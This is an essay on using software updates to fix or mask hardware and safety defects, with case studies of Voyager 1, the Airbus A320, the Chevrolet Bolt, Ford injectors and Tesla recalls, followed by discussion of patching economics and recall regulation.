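This was a full workaround, as the mission lost only some spare memory. The chip was still dead, so reloading the old program would put code back into it and garble the data again.

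Voyager 1 also has a physical problem that software cannot work around. Its plutonium generator produces less power every year, so NASA has switched off instruments to keep the probe running, losing the measurements each one made. Four of the original ten instruments were still operating in 2024.

Software could work around the dead chip because other chips can store code, but nothing else on the probe can supply the missing power. A workaround needs a working part that can take over, and electronic systems have such parts much more often than mechanical ones. If a fuel injector cracks, for example, no other part of the car can stop the petrol from leaking.

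### The Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without any command from the pilots. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the preliminary account on NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial index of US accident records. The autopilot corrected the dip after four or five seconds. The dip probably began as one flight-control computer took over from another, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, BEA.

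The aircraft has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. A high-energy particle passing through a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. According to Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the weakness affected one type of computer, the ELAC B, when it ran software version L104, but not when it ran earlier versions. In the worst case, the elevator could move so far that it overstressed the aircraft's structure.

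Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next passenger flight. On most aircraft a technician could load it into the two computers in turn, which Airbus expected to take three hours of labour. Where the computer or the aircraft could not load software, technicians had to replace both computers.

Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 were still waiting for a fix on 1 December, three days after the alert. The number that needed new hardware is less certain. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) gave an early estimate of about 1,000, and a report on MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, gave 900. On those figures, about five in six aircraft needed only software. But if 900 needed new computers and fewer than 100 were left, airlines must have replaced more than 1,600 computers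 on more than 800 aircraft in three days. They may have done so, or the early estimates may have been too high.

In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of 2,007 registered aircraft needed the change, at $255 each for labour. That figure excludes parts and cancelled flights. Even so, few physical repairs to an airliner cost so little or reach a whole fleet so quickly. Airbus issued its alert 29 days after the JetBlue flight, so finding the cause took far longer than applying the remedy.

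The explanation is still disputed. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) reported that researchers at the University of Surrey found radiation levels that day were normal for that altitude. Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, suggested cosmic rays from outside the solar system as the cause. These arrive all the time, so if he is right, avoiding solar storms would not have protected the aircraft.

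The software determined how much harm a particle could do. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how programmers guard against changed bits. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, the team kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits reversed. If one copy became corrupt, the program restored it from the other two.

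Suppose each copy has a chance *p* of corruption between one check and the next, independently of the others. The method fails only if at least two copies are corrupt at once, and for small *p* the chance of that is about

3*p*²

If *p* is one in a million, this is three in a trillion, over 300,000 times lower than the chance that a single copy is corrupted. Daniels suspects that L104 added functions without enough of this protection and without a cross-check by another channel, but he says outsiders can only guess.

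Putting the old software back removed the hazard, even though particles still strike the chips as they did before. The defect was therefore probably in the design of the L104 software, and the older jets needed new computers only because theirs could not be reloaded. The campaign is good evidence that software can protect a machine from hardware faults, but much weaker evidence that software can make up for a defective part.

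Airlines lost whatever functions L104 had added. Some may have been safety features, since Airbus's alert describes the version as supporting a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard". The current rule from EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, is *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). It still bars L104 from these aircraft but allows later computers that Airbus approves, and it requires airlines to amend their flight manuals. EASA still describes the malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

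### The Chevrolet Bolt

In November 2020 GM recalled about 69,000 Chevrolet Bolt electric cars worldwide because their batteries could catch fire when full or nearly full. GM did not yet know why. As a stopgap, dealers installed software that limited charging to 90 per cent, which cut the 238-mile rated range by about 24 miles.

In spring 2021 GM introduced what it considered the final remedy. Dealers checked each battery and installed diagnostic software to look for signs of trouble. They replaced suspect modules and removed the charging limit from the other cars. In July GM learned that two cars repaired under the recall had caught fire.

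GM and the battery's maker, LG, traced the fires to two rare manufacturing defects that could occur in the same cell: a torn tab on the anode, one of the cell's two electrodes, and a fold in the separator, the thin sheet that keeps the electrodes apart. If the electrodes touch, the cell short-circuits and can ignite. A charging limit reduces the energy in a defective cell but does not repair either defect, so GM decided to replace battery modules. In August 2021 it extended the recall to every Bolt, about 142,000 cars.

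Meanwhile, GM told owners to stay at or below 90 per cent charge, to recharge before the remaining range fell below about 70 miles, and to park outdoors. Ninety per cent of the car's rated 238 miles is 214, so an owner who followed the advice could use only about 144 miles between charges. That is 40 per cent less than the rated range, whereas the charge limit alone would reduce it by 10 per cent.

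The recall cost GM about $2 billion, or roughly $14,000 a car, and LG agreed to bear $1.9 billion of it. Costs this high are a reason a manufacturer might prefer a software remedy.

GM returned to a software remedy in June 2023 for cars from the 2020 to 2022 model years. It installed a new diagnostic program that limited charging to 80 per cent for about 6,200 miles. GM replaced the battery only if the program found an anomaly. Otherwise, the car regained its full range. GM later offered $1,400 to owners who had the program installed. Some owners were angry because they had expected a new battery.

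The change could still have been reasonable. Suppose 100 of 100,000 batteries have the dangerous combination of defects, and a diagnostic program catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the sound ones. GM would replace about 1,100 batteries for $15 million and miss five defective ones. Replacing all 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion, or about $277 million for each extra defective battery removed. Most people would accept the diagnostic program, particularly since many defective batteries would never burn.

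But if the program caught only 60 of the 100, it would leave 40 in use. Whether it is an adequate remedy depends on its detection rate, which outsiders cannot infer from the absence of warnings. GM had also believed in its first diagnostic program, so owners had good reason to ask for evidence that the second worked.

### Ford's fuel injectors

Some Ford Escape and Bronco Sport vehicles have fuel injectors that can crack and leak petrol onto hot parts of the engine. Under the first recall (22V-859, late 2022), dealers installed software that monitored fuel pressure and, if it dropped, warned the driver and reduced engine power. Dealers also fitted a tube to drain leaking fuel away from hot surfaces, although AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls* labels the remedy "software-only". They did not routinely replace the injectors.

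Four more recalls followed:

| Recall | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 22V-859 | Late 2022 | Leak-detection software and a drain tube |
| 24V-187 | March 2024 | Further recall with the same approach |
| 25V-165 | Early 2025 | Third recall, 33,576 vehicles |
| 25V-442 | Summer 2025 | Wider scope |
| 25V-467 | Summer 2025 | 694,271 vehicles, with new injectors added to the remedy |

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because the remedy did not replace defective injectors before they failed. The last recall also began with a software update, an interim measure while Ford prepared the permanent repair. Ford issued the five recalls partly to cover more vehicles, so they do not represent five failed fixes. But owners waited more than two and a half years for a remedy that included the part that cracks.

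A warning also protects less than a charging limit, because it does nothing to prevent the part from failing. If the software detects 90 per cent of leaks in time and 90 per cent of drivers then stop safely, 19 per cent of leaks remain dangerous. The software does not affect ordinary driving, but the vehicle may lose power on a busy road when a leak occurs.

Ford's case is not unique. AutoSoftToday attributes about 15 per cent of 2025's repeat software recalls to remedies that turned out to need new hardware. That is only about five to seven recalls, depending on the counting method, and the classification is one analyst's judgement.

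### Tesla's battery update of 2019

In May 2019, after parked Teslas caught fire in Shanghai and Hong Kong, Tesla sent out a software update that changed the charging and cooling settings on its Model S and Model X cars. It described the update as a precaution. Some owners then found that their cars no longer charged as fully and had less range.

A lawyer for the owners petitioned NHTSA that September to investigate whether Tesla was using software to deal with a battery defect that called for a recall. NHTSA denied the petition in October 2021. It knew of no such fires linked to fast charging in the United States, and of none anywhere since May 2019, so it thought an investigation was unlikely to lead to a recall order.

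The denial was a decision not to investigate, and it did not establish that the batteries were sound. The lack of fires after May 2019 is also ambiguous, since it would be expected if there was no defect or if the update controlled one. An update that controls a defect also removes much of the evidence an owner would need to demand a repair. Because there had been few fires before then, their absence afterward proves little either way. Examining cells from the affected cars would have been more informative.

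NHTSA's decision was defensible given what it knew. An agency with limited staff should generally prioritise hazards that are injuring people over a hazard with no known American cases. Critics can fairly reply that this rule favours a manufacturer that acts before American cases appear, whether or not it discloses what it found.

The loss of range is better documented, because owners sued. In July 2021 Tesla agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle claims about 1,743 Model S cars, including $625 to each owner. Most of the cars had lost about 10 per cent of their maximum battery voltage for three months and about 7 per cent for another seven months. An update in March 2020 was designed to restore the voltage gradually. By the time of the settlement, 1,552 cars had recovered fully and Tesla had replaced the batteries in 57, leaving 134 that had not fully recovered.

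NHTSA knew of no new fires in the 19 months between the March 2020 update and its decision. This suggests that most of the cars did not need the lower voltage permanently. Other changes to charging and cooling may have remained, however, so the lack of fires does not show that the original settings were safe.

### Stopgap or substitute

In *Vehicle Electronics*, the Center for Auto Safety complains that software "fixes" now "abound, even for mechanical defects". The complaint is fair when software replaces a repair that people need. But parts take time to make, and drivers are better off if software reduces the risk while they wait.

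Suppose 100,000 cars have a fault that causes ten fires a year, or 100 over ten years. An update halves the risk and reaches 98 per cent of the cars at once. Workshops can remove the fault completely, but they need two years and only 60 per cent of owners bring their cars in.

| Remedy | Fires in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Update only | 51 |
| Repair only, 60% of cars | 46 |
| Update, then repair of 60% | 23 |
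| Repair only, 98% of cars | 12 |
| Update, then repair of 98% | 6 |

A mediocre update that reaches almost everyone prevents nearly as many fires as a perfect repair that many owners ignore. Adding the repair to the update halves the number of remaining fires. A manufacturer that stops after the update can truthfully claim to have prevented 49 fires, but it fails to prevent another 28 that offering the repair would have stopped.

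The update may also make owners less willing to come in for the repair, because the danger seems to have passed. If only 20 per cent then had the repair, there would be about 42 fires, barely fewer than with the repair alone. A manufacturer should therefore tell owners plainly that the update is temporary.

Machines that learn can make the problem harder to notice. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that retraining a robot after every deviation may teach it to compensate for deteriorating hardware. A loose camera mount, for example, requires repair and recalibration. If engineers instead retrain the robot to allow for the shifted picture, it may work well for months while the mount keeps loosening, without the errors that would have alerted a technician.

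In other cases, the product never had the necessary hardware. Philip Koopman has objected that older Teslas lack adequate hardware for monitoring drivers, which no update can add. Boeing used software on the 737 MAX to compensate for how its larger engines affected handling. A later section describes the consequences.

Three things would distinguish a genuine stopgap from a cheap substitute.

A manufacturer should publish a dated plan for the physical repair that gives the part, its expected rate of production and the date by which the last owner can expect to receive it. If a company needs 69,000 batteries and can make 5,000 a month, the work will take about 14 months. A regulator can then check after three months whether the work is on schedule, which it could not do if the company reported only "remedy under development".

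It should also publish how often updated cars still fail, compared with unaffected cars of the same age. For Ford's injectors, the useful figures would be how many leaks the software caught and how many fires in updated cars came without a warning. Such evidence can sometimes show that a physical repair is unnecessary. Voyager 1 does not need a new chip, and a Bolt does not need a new battery if a good test shows that its current one is sound.

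Finally, owners should receive compensation that reflects the use they lose to the update, such as the 40 per cent of range that cautious Bolt owners gave up in 2021. Monthly payments would be better than a lump sum because they give the company a reason to hurry. At $50 a month for each of 69,000 cars, every month of delay would cost the company about $3.5 million, whereas delay adds no cost after a single payment like Tesla's $625.

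Switching off a function needs the same scrutiny, even though it removes the hazard. Waymo bears much of the loss when it keeps its own cars off freeways, so it has a strong incentive to find a proper remedy. When a carmaker disables a function in cars it has already sold, the owners bear the loss, and the company may have little reason to restore the function.

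## When manufacturers issue fixes and when they do not

Even when new software would remove a hazard, somebody has to decide to write it. Whether a manufacturer does so depends on four conditions:

1. It learns of the fault.
2. It still has the engineers, source code and test equipment to correct it.
3. It can get the new software to the product.
4. It gains more by fixing the fault than by waiting.

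A manufacturer that can repair a million products for almost nothing with a software update has less reason to find faults before selling the products, but also less reason to deny the faults afterwards.

### Learning of the fault

Many programs send their makers an automatic report when they crash. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, mention that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million such reports a day. In their mathematical model, the rate at which a company discovers any one fault after release is

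number of users × share who send reports × detection rate per user

A manufacturer with few users can therefore go a very long time without learning of a fault. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 years of use, and one user in ten reports it. A company with a million cars on the road would receive about ten reports a year. A company with 1,000 medical devices in use would wait a century, on average, for the first report.

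August and Niculescu point out that releasing a product early makes its users testers, who have to live with its faults in the meantime. A fault in a word processor usually loses them some work, but a brake fault may go unreported until an investigator finds it after a crash.

### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) presents the best-known economic model of this choice. A company decides when to release a program and how much to invest in fixing it later. If it waits, it can remove more faults but loses sales. The central assumption is that writing a patch costs the same for a thousand customers as for a million, and that extra copies cost practically nothing.

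A simple formula shows why this matters. The cost of correcting one fault in every unit is

*F* + *c* × *n*

where *F* is the cost of finding and testing the correction, *c* is the cost of applying it to one unit and *n* is the number of units. Suppose *F* is $2 million, and *c* is $1 for an update and $100 for a workshop repair.

| Units in use | Cost per unit, update | Cost per unit, workshop repair |
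|---|---|---|
| 350 | $5,715 | $5,814 |
| 10,000 | $201 | $300 |
| 1,000,000 | $3 | $102 |

For a million units, the update costs $3 million in total and the repair costs $102 million. Suppose another month of testing before release would find five such faults but cost the company $20 million in lost profit. Fixing the faults after release would cost $510 million if they need workshop repairs, so the company should test. If updates can correct them, fixing them later costs only $15 million, and the company does better to release the product now.

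In Arora and colleagues' model, a larger market gives a software company a reason to release a product earlier, with more faults, and patch it later. Market size does not affect the quality of physical goods in this way. Also in the model, a software monopolist releases a product with more faults than a monopolist selling physical goods at comparable costs, and invests more in fixing it after the sale.

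In the model, the monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society. The likely reason is that customers gain from having the program sooner, but the company collects only part of that gain. In a working paper of the same name, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) also considered two competing companies. The company whose product customers valued more released it earlier than a monopolist would, with more faults at first, and made up for them with better support.

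### When a fault can kill before the patch arrives

The model is persuasive for office software, but applying it to a car or an infusion pump requires assumptions that often fail.

One assumption is that a later patch can make up for an earlier fault. A patch can fix the program, but it can't undo injuries or deaths the fault has already caused. In the example above, early release saved the company $5 million. Suppose one of the five faults kills two people before the patch arrives. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the two deaths would count as a loss of about $26 million. The company would consider that loss only to the extent that lawsuits, regulators or lost sales made it pay.

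Another assumption is that the people who suffer from faults are the customers. August and Niculescu describe a 2006 model in which total sales depend on the release time and the level of patching, so a company that neglects its users loses business. But a safety defect can harm people who are not the customers. A pedestrian did not choose the car that hits them, and a patient rarely knows which company made the pump.

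Applying the fix may not be nearly free either. When a dealer or hospital technician has to install the software, the cost is more like that of repairing a physical product. This at least gives the manufacturer a stronger reason to test before the sale.

Early release can still be right for a safety-critical product. Suppose a new automatic braking system would prevent 50 deaths a year, but a fault would cause two a year until engineers corrected it. Holding the system back for six months to find the fault would prevent one death but allow 25. This reasoning doesn't justify the early release of a new touchscreen menu, which prevents no deaths.

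A company can also improve how it writes software, which makes the trade-off between selling early and selling a sound product less severe than the model might suggest. August and Niculescu cite figures for companies graded by how well they define, measure and control their development work. Those in the lowest grade averaged 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code, and those in the highest averaged 1.05. Better development costs money too, however, and cheap patches give companies less reason to pay for it.

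### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

Arora, Telang and two colleagues studied in 2010 whether companies patch security flaws faster once the flaws are public. They used records from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that reports flaws to the companies responsible and normally publishes them after 45 days, patched or not. They combined these with records from SecurityFocus, a website where people also published flaws. They then estimated how likely a company was to patch a still-unpatched flaw at any given moment, before and after disclosure.

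Disclosing a flaw made the company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any moment. For example, if a company had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day while the flaw was secret, half of patches would take more than 69 days. At 2.5 per cent a day after disclosure, half would be out within 28 days. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and makers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, released patches faster than makers of closed software.

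The estimate may be too high because the disclosures were not random. A flaw sometimes becomes public because criminals are already using it, and the company would then have hurried to fix it anyway. But a second set of public data gave consistent results, and the mechanism is plausible because customers cannot complain about a flaw they don't know about.

The main argument for keeping a security flaw quiet until a patch is ready is that publishing it also helps attackers exploit it. That argument is much weaker for most safety defects. If a carmaker announces that its brakes may fail on long descents, drivers can avoid long descents, and criminals gain little they can exploit. The case for telling car owners early is therefore probably stronger than the evidence from computer security suggests.

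Other companies can also put pressure on a manufacturer to issue a fix. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of companies and measured how long each company took to patch. Both direct rivals and companies in different markets affected patching time when they had the same flaw. A plausible reason is that the first company to patch a shared flaw draws attention to it. Carmakers that buy the same part from one supplier are in a similar position.

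### Why a cheap remedy makes a defect easier to admit

The low cost of software updates tempts companies to sell products too early, but it also makes it easier for them to admit defects afterwards. If a workshop repair costs $100 and an update costs $1, fixing a million products costs $1 million by update instead of $100 million by repair, excluding engineering.

The $100 figure is realistic. ABI Research's *By 2028, Automakers Will Save US$1.5 Billion Using Over-the-Air Updates* (2023) estimates that American recalls requiring in-person software updates cost carmakers half a billion dollars a year. Kiplinger's *Car Makers Look To Cut the Cost of Recalls* reports that software problems led to the recall of nearly 10 million cars in 2022, and that nearly half had to go to a dealer. Together, these figures work out at a little over $100 a car, though the half-billion is a consultancy's estimate.

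A company that admits a defect faces other costs besides repair. Suppose that lawsuits and bad publicity will cost the company $30 million if it announces the defect now. If it denies the defect, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will expose it. Exposure would cost the company $200 million in damages, penalties and lost sales, and it would still have to fix the cars.

| | Workshop repair | Update |
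|---|---|---|
| Cost of fixing a million cars | $100 million | $1 million |
| Total cost of admitting the defect now | $130 million | $31 million |
| Average cost of denying it | $90 million | $60 million |

A company that cared only about money would deny the defect if fixing it required a workshop repair, but admit it if an update could fix it. Denial saves money unless the chance of exposure is above about 43 per cent for a repair, or about 15 per cent for an update.

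The motive to avoid repair costs has nearly disappeared, but the motive to avoid lawsuits and publicity is as strong as before. It now accounts for almost all of the $31 million. A company that thinks it has a 1 in 10 chance of being caught would still come out ahead by keeping quiet. (It could also send the update without mentioning the defect, a practice that a later section examines.)

Companies do appear to care about publicity. Carmakers announced 73 per cent of recalls in clusters, which lasted 34 days on average, according to research described in FenderBender's *Study* (2021). A recall attracts less attention when several others are in the news. The University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business explains that the share price of the first company to announce a recall in a cluster falls further the longer it has been since the previous cluster ended. The fall is smaller for a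 company that follows soon after the first than for one that follows towards the end. So a company that wants to limit the damage has a reason to wait for a competitor to announce first and then follow quickly. Some clusters may have a more innocent explanation, such as several carmakers discovering a fault in the same supplier's part.

Cheap delivery does not reduce this motive for delay, but clearer reporting might. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suggests separating "virtual recalls" from "physical recalls". In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* (2024), he regrets that news stories often don't mention early on that owners need not go anywhere. If a headline makes a wireless recall of two million cars look like two million trips to a dealer, the carmaker is blamed for inconvenience it did not cause. According to the trade newsletter Dealership Guy, NHTSA formally acknowledged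 the difference for the first time in December 2024, after years of urging by investors and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive.

A milder label may also lead the public to think the defect is less serious. Smith argues that an easy fix does not reduce the seriousness of the underlying safety problem, because both hardware and software defects can be trivial or deadly.

### Whether wireless updates lead to earlier recalls

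If cheap remedies make defects easier to admit, carmakers with wireless updates should file recalls sooner and for smaller faults. Some evidence from before such updates existed supports this. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, studied recalls by the six largest carmakers between 1980 and 1998 and found that manufacturers were more likely to start the inexpensive ones. NHTSA tended to start recalls that were larger, concerned less hazardous defects, and involved older models and financially weak companies.

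One would expect this pattern if cost discourages companies from coming forward. Encouragingly, they were readier to act on the more dangerous defects. But who starts a recall is a rough measure of willingness, because a manufacturer can start one voluntarily after having the evidence for two years without acting on it.

Delay can be measured more directly. *The Recall Decision Exposed* presents data on 2,120 American recalls by 27 carmakers from 2009 to 2018, including how long each company took to decide on a recall after learning of the defect. The data stop just before wireless recalls became common, but researchers could extend them to compare recalls by the same company before and after it gained wireless updates, for defects of similar severity. There should be enough cases, since Exponent's *Can Over-the-Air Updates Help Improve Vehicle Recall Compliance?* (2024) counts more than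 300 models from 23 brands in wireless recalls by 2023.

Two things would complicate such a study. First, companies themselves report when they learned of a defect, and a company that is slow to file may also claim it learned later than it did. Second, connected cars send back data that can reveal faults earlier, so a carmaker might file sooner after the first failure without being any more willing to admit a fault.

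Tesla's two recalls of April 2026 fit the hypothesis, since the company took 17 days to decide on the camera recall and about six months on the rotor recall. But the rotor decision may have taken longer because cracked metal takes time to test, regardless of what the remedy costs.

Tesla's recall totals are even less conclusive. Dealership Guy, citing Barron's, reports that only about 39,000 of the vehicles Tesla recalled in 2024 needed a physical repair, compared with more than three million of Ford's. These figures show how the two companies fix their cars, but not which admits defects more readily. Tesla may have more software defects, or it may be filing recalls that another company would have resisted.

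Tesla's recall of 2.2 million cars over small lettering on warning lights is a possible example of the latter. American law lets a carmaker ask NHTSA to excuse a breach of a standard if the breach has no real effect on safety. If the repair had cost $100 a car, Tesla could have saved $220 million by asking. With an update, it was probably simpler to correct the lettering.

### Before the fix is ready

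A manufacturer that has admitted a defect may still need weeks to write and test the correction. If the product is connected, the manufacturer can act in the meantime. Smith lists three options: disable the faulty feature, restrict it to what he calls a "limp-home mode", or leave it on until the fix is ready. He writes that manufacturers may now have to make decisions in seconds that used to take weeks.

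Suppose a fault makes an automatic braking system sometimes stop cars for no reason. Each month the system prevents 20 crashes across the fleet and causes five, so leaving it on prevents a net 15. Disabling it would prevent none. Restricting it to low speeds might prevent 18 and cause one, a net 17, which would make it the best choice.

A manufacturer worried mainly about lawsuits might switch off a feature that saves more people than it harms, because the victims of the five crashes can sue, while the people spared the other 20 will never know the feature protected them.

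### When support ends

In their model, August and Niculescu include a date after which the company stops all work on the program, although customers can keep using it. They assume that most customers will have stopped using it by then. This is reasonable for an office program, which people can replace in an afternoon, but less so for a car, and plainly false for an implant.

The Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight, gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures to a small computer worn on the body, which converted them into signals for electrodes on the retina. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that Second Sight had stopped making the device in 2019 and dismissed most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went out of business. More than 350 people had the company's implants in their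 eyes. They could keep using them, but if something broke, they depended on someone having a spare part.

By 2021 the company had lost the capacity to correct a dangerous flaw in the device's software, though the code itself would have been no harder to fix than in 2018. The expense would have discouraged even a healthy company, because a $2 million correction for 350 users comes to about $5,700 each. Software is cheap to repair when the cost is spread over many users, which hardly helps people with rare devices.

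A regulator could require manufacturers to deposit their source code, test equipment and signing keys with a third party, which would release them if support ended. That would help, but new engineers would still lack much of the knowledge that the original engineers never wrote down. NASA could repair Voyager 1 in 2024, after 46 years in space, because it had kept paying a team to maintain it. Money set aside at sale to keep such a team together might help patients more than a copy of the code.

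### European duties to keep fixing

The European Union has recently adopted two laws that are relevant to this problem. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to deal with security flaws throughout a support period, and generally to supply the updates free of charge. The period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and last at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be told at the time of purchase when the period ends.

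Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and deliver a final report within 14 days of having a remedy.

The Act will help with products such as home routers and factory controllers, but it does little for most of the machines whose failure can kill. It excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules on safety, certified aviation products and medical devices, which have their own rules. It also covers only security, so it does not require a manufacturer to correct an arithmetic mistake that makes a program open a valve too late if no attacker could exploit the mistake.

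The new Product Liability Directive covers cars, aircraft and medical devices, and treats software itself as a product. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to govern those already on sale. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. Under the directive, they lose that defence if the defect results from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe and supplying those updates was within their control. An owner's refusal to install an update is outside the manufacturer's control.

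The directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries that result from not writing an update, which raises the cost of waiting, but it does not order them to write one. It also allows courts to order a company to disclose evidence, and to presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. In the example of the million cars, suppose this raised the chance of exposure from 10 to 20 per cent. The law would then have the most influence where the remedy is cheap. The average cost of denying a defect that an update could fix would rise from about $20 million to $40 million, making it cheaper to admit the defect, at $31 million. For a defect that needs a workshop repair, denial would cost $60 million and admission $130 million, so the company would still have a financial reason to deny it.

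Claims for damages generally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, but the average car on European roads is more than 12 years old. The threat of damages also has little effect on a company that has run out of money, as Second Sight nearly did.

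## Which software changes must be reported

American carmakers can send out most software updates without reporting a problem to the regulator, NHTSA. An update counts as a recall only if it corrects a breach of a federal safety standard or a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, and the delivery method makes no difference. The manufacturer initially decides, usually in private, which updates qualify. In 2021 NHTSA challenged Tesla for not filing an update as a recall. The investigation behind that challenge led to a recall of two million cars two years later.

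### The legal test

A breach of a standard is usually easier to establish than a defect because an engineer can measure the breach. When Tesla recalled 2.2 million cars over the lettering on their warning lights, nobody had to show that a driver had misread the lights.

Identifying a safety defect requires more judgement. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* defines a defect as including any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. This definition is nearly circular, so most arguments are about whether the risk is unreasonable. The law also covers "nonoperational safety", so a car that may catch fire while parked can have a safety defect. According to Raviv, the former NHTSA chief counsel, the agency considers the type of component, its importance to safe operation, the circumstances in which it failed and the number of failures.

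Smith, the law professor, points out that a manufacturer need not recall a car to make a reasonably safe system safer. It can instead issue a technical service bulletin or run what the industry calls a customer satisfaction campaign. The same software change could therefore require a recall for a model that was dangerous without it, but not for one that was already reasonably safe.

A function that works as designed can still be a safety defect. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars whose driving software could let them roll through some junctions with stop signs, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022). Tesla had offered this "rolling stop" as a feature and switched it off with an update.

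Some updates that prevent crashes are not recalls. Smart Summon lets owners move a parked Tesla with their phones. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) records 97 crashes, mostly with parking gates, short posts and parked cars, and no injuries. While NHTSA investigated, Tesla released six updates to help the cars detect gates and snow-covered cameras. The agency closed the case in April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor, and Tesla issued no recall, as Electrek reported.

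NHTSA closed another case two months later, although far more owners had complained. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 Teslas, out of 695,000, whose driver-assistance software had slowed them suddenly for no visible reason. They typically lost 10 to 20 miles an hour on fast roads. The agency identified no collisions. Tesla released two updates in early 2022, and reports had fallen to 19 a year by 2025.

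NHTSA evidently gave more weight to severity than to the number of complaints. But these decisions give manufacturers limited guidance, because NHTSA said in both cases that it had not ruled out a safety defect. Both decisions also came more than a year after Tesla's first update, long after the company had to decide whether to file.

### What a recall requires

A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of when it knew or should have known of the defect or breach. It must write to owners within 60 days of that report, according to NHTSA's *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025), and write again later if the remedy was not ready. The U.S. Code requires the letter to describe the defect clearly, assess the risk and explain how to get the free remedy. The letter must also tell owners how to inform the government if the manufacturer fails to provide it.

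Progress reports follow for about five years. NHTSA's *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display/FMVSS 111* (2026), a letter about the Tesla camera recall, asks for eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones.

The words "should have known" prevent a company from gaining time by ignoring the evidence, but the company itself writes the chronology of events. Tesla's engineers learned of the delayed camera picture on 10 April 2026. Tesla dated its recall decision to 27 April and filed on 4 May, the fifth working day after that. One could argue that the five-day period should have started on or soon after 10 April, since the delayed picture was itself the breach. Tesla could reply that it first had to find out which cars were affected. NHTSA raised no objection in its letter.

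Updates that are not recalls can still carry a smaller reporting duty. An NHTSA spokesperson told Teslarati, for its article *This petition urges the NHTSA to stop calling OTA updates ‘recalls’*, that manufacturers must send the agency any communication to owners or dealers about an update that addresses a defect, even if the defect is unrelated to safety. The agency learns little from this if the manufacturer tells owners and dealers only that the update makes general improvements.

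### Tesla's emergency-light update

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because Teslas using it had hit police cars, fire engines and other vehicles stopped at accident scenes. The crashes had injured 17 people and killed one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices*. In late September, Tesla sent out an update without filing a recall. The update helped Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and adjust the car's speed.

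On 12 October NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice for any wireless update that "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety". The word "mitigates" is important, because it means that a company cannot avoid filing by arguing that its update only reduces the danger. The agency did not claim that the September update met this test. It asked Tesla for the information it needed to decide:

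- the events that led to the update, including any incidents on the road
- which cars had received it, and why others could not
- whether it would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation
- whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, its technical or legal reasons.

The question about past crashes was awkward for Tesla because either the update would have prevented them, which made the old software look more dangerous, or it would not have, which suggested that the update did little for the problem it was meant to address. Tesla could have made a respectable argument that the old software was reasonably safe and the new version safer still, since Autopilot only assists the driver, who is responsible for noticing a fire engine.

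The public does not know whether Tesla made that argument. The company had until 1 November to respond, and NHTSA warned of fines of up to $22,992 a day, capped at about $115 million, if it did not answer fully. These fines were for withholding information, not for failing to file a recall. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021), dated the same day as the October letter, Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire response, so there is no public version. Carrier Management (2021) reported that Tesla had done the same with its answers to earlier questions. Some of this material may have included trade secrets, but a legal argument for not filing a recall is hardly one. Other manufacturers would have benefited from seeing any such argument and NHTSA's reply.

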